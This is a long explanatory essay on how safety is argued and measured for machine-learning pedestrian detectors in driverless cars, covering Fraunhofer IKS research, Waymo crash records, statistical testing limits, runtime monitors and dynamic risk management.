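The cautious estimate falls to 94%. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, Fraunhofer IKS's popular account of the same example, gives a figure of about 95%. Imperfect data coverage lowers the estimate further, to 91% if the test data cover 99% of the specified combinations of conditions and to 70% if they cover 90%.

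The calibration step is questionable. Recall depends only on hits and misses, and temperature scaling can change a network's calibration without changing any of its answers. The method would then give a different cautious recall for a network that recognises the same signs. Herd and Burton acknowledge that someone still has to check how well their distributions match the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the calculation is useful for making engineers state their doubts but less reliable for measuring them.

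### How safe is safe enough?

Trapp's benchmark in *Why Safety Matters* is that "introducing new technology must not increase risk". He applies this to every road user, so a car that protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians would fail even if it reduced total injuries. He adds that even a looser reading of the principle could not justify the gap of five to eight orders of magnitude between what excellent machine learning achieves and what safety requires.

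Crash data allow a rough check of that range. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven by June 2026, or one per 2.9 million miles. If a driver has to react to a pedestrian every ten miles, that is one such crash per 290,000 encounters. A detector that missed one pedestrian in a thousand would then be about 290 times worse than a human, or between two and three orders of magnitude, if every miss injured someone.

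Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a recent detector on American street scenes. It found 65% of the labelled people, a score common in research. Missing 35% of pedestrians in real encounters would be about five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) worse than human driving. But many of the people in such pictures are far away or half hidden, and a car gets more than one look at them. The lower end of Trapp's range is plausible if one reads a detector's score on single pictures as an injury rate, a mistake he wants people to avoid.

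Showing by testing that a failure rate is low enough is a separate problem. The earlier estimate of 300 million encounters rests on the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

Showing that the cars match human drivers on pedestrian injuries would take about 870,000 encounters without an injury, or 8.7 million miles on the same assumption. Deaths are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to between 340 and 430 million miles, and even that would show only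 that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

### One missed frame is not an accident

Video frames from the same encounter are too similar to count as separate trials. A camera that records 30 images a second takes 150 pictures of a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds, all showing the same person in the same coat and the same light. If the coat causes the network to miss her in one picture, it may miss her in all of them, and the engineers have learned about only one encounter. Counting frames would turn two million encounters into 300 million trials, which would make the test appear large enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a hundred million.

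The formula also assumes the same *p* for every encounter, but conditions differ. In the CUBICS experiment, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 65% with seemingly very little uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22. Herd and colleagues keep a separate opinion for each situation and weight it by how often the situation occurs. The overall recall stays at 65%, but its uncertainty is 21 times larger because the calculation now accounts for how little is known about the detector's performance in fog.

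A missed frame does not necessarily cause a collision either. Suppose the car fails to brake in time only if the network misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, and that it misses 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing all ten would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a dark coat caused all the misses, that probability could be as high as 10%. The same frame error rate can therefore correspond to failure probabilities that differ by a factor of up to a billion.

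Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, object that safety cases for perception components leave this step out. They cite an earlier template with a limit of 89 crashes per million miles at the top and a detector that recognises traffic lights in 87% of images at the bottom. Nothing in between shows how the 87% affects the 89. To fill the gap, they define patterns of errors that are dangerous in a particular driving scenario and multiply three probabilities for each:

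crash risk = P(scenario) × P(error pattern | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and pattern)

The total is the sum over all scenarios, plus an allowance for those the engineers have overlooked. The method counts only dangerous errors, so missing a pedestrian just ahead affects the result, but missing one 200 metres away does not. Engineers must also state when errors are independent. Salay and colleagues treat localisation errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but not those caused by a reflective car, because the reflection persists.

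Their allowance for overlooked scenarios is less convincing. They suggest basing it on a list of situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6% uncovered. But the list describes how people crash, and a network may fail in situations that no human driver would find difficult.

The Fraunhofer work partly links machine-learning metrics to safety requirements. Its contracts state what the network must guarantee and what it may assume about the rest of the car, and Burton had used such contracts before Salay and colleagues wrote. But Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) still describe the link as often unclear, and CUBICS applies its contracts to a single component, leaving combining them across several to future work. An engineer can now state much better what is known about the detector's recall in fog, but still needs something like Salay's multiplication to work out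 how many people the car would hit.

### Crash records from driverless fleets

The crash record of a fleet on public roads gives more direct evidence, because it reflects the whole system. By June 2026, Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 3 instead of 58. It also reported 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 86% fewer with injured cyclists and 82% fewer with injured motorcyclists, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

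Outside evidence is consistent with this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. The reduction was still 90% when the comparison was with newer human-driven cars with modern assistance systems.

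Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that the comparison is difficult because data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through. Waymo reports even slight contacts, while people never report many of their crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this underreporting in its figures for all injuries but not in its figures for serious injuries, so the latter probably make its cars look slightly worse than they are. Its human benchmark also leaves out motorways. These problems are too small to account for a reduction of 80% or 90%.

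On these city streets, Waymo's cars meet Trapp's benchmark for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers. Trapp has a stricter test for weighing deaths caused by a machine against lives saved. The lives saved would have to outweigh the deaths by several orders of magnitude, if the trade is acceptable at all. Few safety technologies could pass that test. Waymo's cars avoided 55 serious crashes and had 3, a ratio of about 18 to 1, or a little over one order of magnitude. The ratio is only a rough guide because the 3 include crashes for which someone else may have been to blame.

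Waymo's record does not show how good any single component is. Its cars also carry radar and laser scanners, which could correct the errors of a mediocre camera network and keep the crash rate low. This fits Trapp's view that a system can be safe despite an unsafe network. For the same reason, another manufacturer cannot use Waymo's record as evidence that a car with a different design is safe.

Waymo also cannot simply apply this record to new software. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles with 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo reports now. The fleet has evidently stayed safe as it has grown and changed, but a long average can hide one bad release. In the four cities where it has driven longest, Waymo covered about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 7 million every two weeks. Two weeks is the upper end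 of the update cycle in Trapp's slides. If a new version drove that far without a serious crash, the 3/*p* rule would show only that its serious-crash rate was below about 0.4 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so even a fleet of this size cannot establish within one update cycle that a new release is as safe as a human driver when it comes to serious crashes.

### Individual cases and general standards

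In *Why Safety Matters*, Trapp advised against generic standards for safe AI because he saw no commonly accepted methods to put into them, and he did not recommend basing standards on best guesses. He argued that engineers should instead build a complete case for each system, monitor the system in the field and let the standards grow out of experience. He thought safety standards for AI should focus on giving these individual cases a legal basis.

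The car industry did not wait decades for that experience. ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles, was published in 2024. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains that it complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. Its guidance on system architecture is generic, however, so engineers still have to work out the design for their own application. Trapp was wrong if he expected the industry to hold off on a general standard, but his advice about individual cases has held up well.

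His institute now helps put the standards into practice. In the Safe AI Engineering project, 24 partners, including Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab, are developing a safety argument for a pedestrian detector in three use cases of increasing complexity. The project runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with a budget of €34.5 million. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the institute co-leads the work on the formal basis of the argument, which includes deriving requirements from the standards and measuring how far the system fulfils its contracts. The partners want their method to be the basis for a uniform proof of safety. That is closer to a general standard than Trapp's early advice was, though they are developing the method on a specific system.

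### Collecting tomorrow's evidence today

In his 2025 slides, Trapp proposes "predictive assurance" to deal with the shortage of evidence for new releases. Engineers write the assurance argument for a future release while the current one is still on the road. They mark the claims that lack evidence and add a data collector to the current release to gather it. The new software runs in shadow mode, processing the camera images in the background without influencing the driving.

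Suppose a manufacturer wants to extend its operating domain to fog at dawn and dusk. To support a miss rate below 1% in these conditions, it needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss. Only 22 of the 24,650 people in the CUBICS data appeared in such fog, so an engineer collecting images at random would need about 336,000 people to find 300. A collector that saves only foggy scenes could gather them from a large fleet.

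The slides present the idea as a diagram, without results. CUBICS provides a way to update the estimates as such data arrive, but Herd and colleagues tested it in a simulation and on a public dataset, not on a fleet. The pedestrians in that dataset had already been labelled by hand. On the road, somebody or something has to determine whether a pedestrian was there, and comparing the current software with the new software won't reveal pedestrians that both miss. Shadow mode also cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the new software's driving, so some of the evidence about driving in fog will still have to come from the first cars that use the software there.

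## Limiting the harm of perception errors during operation

However good the assurance case is, the detectors in the first cars to drive in fog will miss some pedestrians. Whether a miss hurts anyone then depends on the rest of the car. The most direct protection is a runtime monitor, which checks the detector's output before the car acts on it.

### From a failed check to the brakes

Many times a minute, the monitor receives the camera image, the network's boxes and confidence scores, distances from radar or a laser scanner, the car's speed and the readings of its rain and light sensors. Before the network produces any output, the monitor can check whether the car is still in its operating domain, the conditions its engineers planned for. The car has left that domain if the image has too little contrast or the rain sensor registers a downpour. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine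 Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, French researchers outside Fraunhofer, find that simple checks on the image are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather. These checks are worse at detecting subtler changes, such as people wearing winter coats when the detector was trained on summer pictures.

The monitor then checks the uncertainty estimate for each box. If an ensemble's scores for the figure beside the hedge varied widely, the monitor would flag that detection as doubtful. This check cannot catch a pedestrian the network misses, because without a box there is no score to check.

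Plausibility checks can find some of the people the network misses. If the network detects a pedestrian in eight successive images but not in the ninth, it has probably missed her, because a person on an open road would not disappear between images. Finding someone the network never detected requires another sensor. If the radar measures a solid object 20 metres ahead where the network has drawn no box, the monitor has to treat the network's output as wrong. The survey also describes a method that adds a second camera with a nearly identical view and treats disagreements between the two views as signs of a missed object. Such comparisons work for position and shape but are little help in telling a person from a post.

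The car's response matters as much as the check, but most studies in the survey only flag a possible error. If a figure 60 metres ahead is doubtful, the car should slow down while it collects more images. A camera that records 30 images a second supplies 15 in half a second. If the radar detects an unexplained object at 20 metres, the car should switch to a simpler control channel that ignores the network and brakes for any obstacle. If mud covers the lens, the car has to pull over and stop.

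Many systems hand control to a human driver or brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover is hazardous when the driver must react quickly, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. A simpler channel is also hard to build, because few simple controllers can steer a car through traffic without learned perception. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architectures for AI Systems* sets the goal of reaching a safe state at any time without switching the system off, as a car in the middle lane of a motorway would need to do.

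### The monitor in fog

The following numbers are illustrative. A detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of the misses:

P(unnoticed miss) = P(miss) × P(no alarm | miss) = 1/1,000 × 5% = 1/20,000

The second probability applies only to cases where the network has already failed, and these may be difficult for the monitor as well. Suppose half the misses happen in fog, where the monitor catches only 50%:

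clear weather: 1/2,000 × 5% = 1/40,000

fog: 1/2,000 × 50% = 1/4,000

total: 11/40,000 ≈ 1/3,600

That is more than five times the original figure. Fog accounts for ten of every eleven unnoticed misses, so detecting fog would help far more than a better monitor for clear weather. If a visibility sensor recognises fog nine times out of ten, and the car then slows down enough to make a miss harmless, the contribution from fog falls to 1 in 40,000 and the total returns to 1 in 20,000. This assumes that the sensor and the monitor do not tend to fail in the same patches of fog. Fraunhofer IKS similarly argues in *Autonomous Driving* that a car that cannot build a precise model of the situation in bad weather must not carry on as before, but must judge its own state and operate under restrictions.

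The monitor will also intervene when nothing is wrong. If it makes one decision a second and 1 in every 1,000 is a false alarm, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. A car that travels at 20 miles an hour, has to react to a pedestrian every ten miles and misses 1 in 1,000 will miss one about every 500 hours. In that time, the monitor raises 1,800 false alarms. If each delays the car by ten seconds, the car loses 1% of its time, which passengers might accept. If each leads to a two-minute stop, it loses 12%. Engineers can therefore use a more sensitive monitor if most of its alarms lead only to a mild reaction.

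### Four plus one

The same conflict between misses and false alarms motivates the institute's "four plus one safety architecture". An unsigned article in its *Safe Intelligence Magazine* for 2019/2020 describes the architecture, and the institute lists the article on Trapp's profile among pieces by and about him. The four levels are the ones Trapp described to Hengl, from a more robust network through monitoring and adaptation to learning from the field.

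The article explains why the first two levels depend on each other. A monitor that treats the network as a black box, using only its outputs, is either unsafe or raises too many false alarms. Engineers should therefore make the network at least a "grey box" that supplies usable measures of its own quality. The pedestrian monitor could then ignore a brief flicker in a distant bounding box when estimated uncertainty is low, and slow the car when estimated uncertainty is high.

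The "plus one" is a set of analysis methods that applies to all four levels. Engineers have often been able to reuse a general safety architecture, but according to the article, this is too costly for systems that learn. Engineers have to fit the architecture to each system, because a detector that fails in fog needs a different monitor from one that fails on cyclists.

### What the worst case costs

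A rule that always assumes the worst slows the car even without false alarms. If a woman at the kerb may step out at any moment, the car has to be able to stop before reaching her. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car may drive at 33 km/h when a person is 10 metres ahead, 21 km/h at 5 metres and 11 km/h at 2 metres. Nearly all the people it slows down for will stay where they are.

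Dynamic risk management replaces the fixed assumption with an assessment of the current situation. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, describe a cycle in which the system monitors its surroundings, assesses the risk and its own capabilities, plans a response and carries it out. The capabilities of a car would include its braking power on a wet road and the distance its camera can cover in the rain. A much simplified version of the risk calculation is

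risk = P(person steps out | situation) × P(serious injury | person steps out, speed)

Suppose the engineers accept a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury for each person the car passes. An adult reading at a bus stop with her back to the road steps out once in a million times, and at 50 km/h half of these cases end in serious injury. The risk is one in two million, so the car can keep its speed. A child running after a ball steps out one time in ten. Even if the car slows to 30 km/h, where only 5% of such cases end in serious injury, the risk is one in 200, so the car has to stop.

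Fraunhofer IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York developed this approach for robotaxis and motorway pilots in LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems). According to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on recognising situations and monitoring the uncertainty involved, and York worked on the safety argument. The researchers used causal Bayesian networks, which link risk factors through conditional probabilities and can represent several dangers at once, such as a pedestrian on the left and a cyclist on the right.

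Rasmus Adler, who managed the project at IESE, said in 2023 that the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. The partners still had to refine it for complex traffic before the project's planned end in June 2024. In July 2024, Driving Vision News' *Lopaas* reported that the project had developed its architecture. Adler gave no figures for speed or safety, so his praise for the warehouse version is hard to assess.

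Dynamic risk management also makes the car depend more on the network whose errors it is meant to guard against. If the network mistakes the running child for the reading adult, the estimated probability that the child will step out is 100,000 times too low, and the car drives past at 50 km/h. A car that assumed the worst case would have been driving slowly, ready to stop. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study how uncertain perception affects such risk estimates. Until they have done so, engineers could let the car use the lower estimate only when its perception is reliable enough, and have it assume the worst case otherwise.

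### Adapting the car to the fog

Trapp's idea of resilience goes further and lets the system change itself. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding resilience* (2022), he compares such a system to an ant colony that adapts its behaviour to survive in a new habitat. He distinguishes this from robustness, which means doing the same thing under harder conditions. In fog, a robust car would keep relying on its camera for as long as possible, whereas a resilient one might give more weight to the radar, slow down and stop overtaking.

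Trapp argues that many systems already adapt, but that developers have mixed the adaptation into the ordinary software or trained it into a network, where nobody can control it. He wants it in a separate, explicit part of the system. In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Complexity Challenge* (2022), he starts with planned adaptation, in which engineers work out and verify all the permitted configurations during development and the car only has to select one. This kind is easier to assure, but the number of configurations grows quickly as components are added. Five components with three settings each can form 243 combinations, and ten can form 59,049.

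With self-adaptation, the car searches for a suitable configuration while driving, within limits set by its engineers. It only has to analyse its current situation, and it can use the measured visibility instead of assuming the worst case. Trapp does not expect the car to invent new concepts. He leaves that to the engineers who study the situations it could not handle.

In *Adaptively Managing Reliability of Machine Learning Perception under Changing Operating Conditions*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2023) present self-adaptive software that learns how operating conditions affect each perception component and adapts the perception system accordingly. It treats every network as a black box, so engineers can replace one without redesigning the rest. Fraunhofer IKS's *New approach to mitigate the unknown environmental impact on perception* (2023) reports a ten-fold improvement in reliability for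 a system that combined several kinds of sensor in conditions such as rain, snow and fog, but it does not define reliability or give a starting value. The improvement could, for example, mean cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1%, which would still leave a car far too dangerous to drive, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

### When the monitor fails too

These protections are also software, so engineers have to assure them too. The same condition may make the network, the monitor and the adaptation logic fail at once, as in the fog example. If the monitor is also a neural network, the engineers have two unsafe components to deal with.

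Trapp wants the protective part of the system to be explicit and based on general concepts. It does not need to recognise a camel to determine that the car cannot drive through a solid body. When its concepts do not cover a situation, the car has to react safely, even if that means an emergency stop. Schneider and colleagues likewise want safety to depend on a last layer of defence, which can be simple and conventional. The outer layers should be good enough that the car ideally never needs it.

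This approach works well for the logic but less well for its inputs. Engineers can verify a rule to brake for every solid object, but the rule has no effect if no sensor detects the object. They would also have to show how often the camera and radar fail together, which they can't determine by verifying the software.

In their survey of existing monitors, Ferreira and colleagues find conflicting experimental results and draw no definite conclusion about which methods work. In an earlier study led by Ferreira, several methods performed poorly even though their original papers had reported good results. Ferreira and colleagues also warn in the survey against equating unfamiliar inputs with dangerous ones, because a network can handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. They see an advantage in developing the monitor separately from the network, since data scientists and safety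 experts who work on different parts are less likely to build in the same bias.

Trapp's own group has had similar difficulties. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor from human-readable fuzzy rules, which describe conditions by degrees instead of sharp limits. It sorted street images into ten groups by features such as weather, time of day and contrast, and marked two groups as unreliable, one of them very dark city streets on clear nights. The researchers excluded these two groups from the operating domain and compared several monitors on the remaining 87% of the test images. They counted a miss as dangerous if the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead.

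| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught (% of images) | Needless alarms (% of images) |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.15 | 43 |
| Decision tree | 0.11 | 40 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22 | 39 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 3 |

The fuzzy monitor hardly disturbed the car's operation, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. The neural network caught most of them but raised needless alarms on three out of four images. According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the other monitors while preserving availability, but these results do not support the safety claim. Salvi and colleagues argue that excluding the worst conditions had left little to gain. That is partly fair, since dangerous misses remained in only about 0.5% of the images. But that is roughly ten images, too few to rank the monitors with confidence.

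The fuzzy monitor did somewhat better when the researchers counted every missed object. About 55% of its alarms were correct, compared with 46% for random alarms, but it caught only about 4% of the errors. Its readable rules are probably more useful during development, when an engineer can see which conditions to exclude, than as a last safeguard during operation.

The paper's safety case does not establish how often missed frames would lead to a crash. It arrives at 5.1 dangerous misses per 10,000 frames and cautiously counts each one as a crash. At ten frames a second, that would mean about 18 crashes an hour, but the paper describes a crash as requiring 14 missed frames in a row.

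### A simulated robot and a stream of updates

Hitachi commissioned Fraunhofer IKS to test a protective architecture on a robot. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in different ways. The engineers surrounded the learned controller with an "AI Safety Envelope", a set of measures that protect, monitor and check it. The design builds on work that Trapp and three colleagues published in 2018.

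In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share of safe runs, and combining them all raised it more than any single measure did. The envelope sometimes intervened when the robot could have finished safely without it, but the institute considers the lost productivity acceptable. It gives no percentages for the safety gain or the lost productivity. The envelope also guarded movement planning, where a check can compare a proposed path with the worker's position. A pedestrian monitor must detect that a position is missing, which is harder.

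A car's protection against perception errors also has to change with its software. Retraining the pedestrian detector may remove its weakness in fog but create a new one at dusk, which a monitor fitted to the old network may not detect. AutoDevSafeOps, a publicly funded German project that ran for three years from October 2022, developed methods for keeping vehicles safe through such changes. Fraunhofer IKS was one of many partners in the project, which produced the fuzzy monitor.

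Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025), in *MANNHEIM*, the project's final report, divide the work into seven phases: plan, create, verify, package, configure, release and monitor. If monitoring reveals that the detector misses cyclists at dusk, for example, engineers plan new training data, retrain and verify the network, prepare the update for the right vehicles, release it and monitor the new version. The partners produced more than 80 building blocks for this cycle, including tests in shadow mode and ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, and demonstrated the approach in four industrial use cases. The report's summary concludes that safe continuous development is possible in vehicles and shortens the time to a safe release, but gives no figure for the time saved.

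Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* offers to help companies monitor both their software and the assumptions in their safety case. For example, if a new bumper weakens the radar signal so that the radar catches 80% instead of 90% of the pedestrians the network misses, twice as many pedestrians go undetected.
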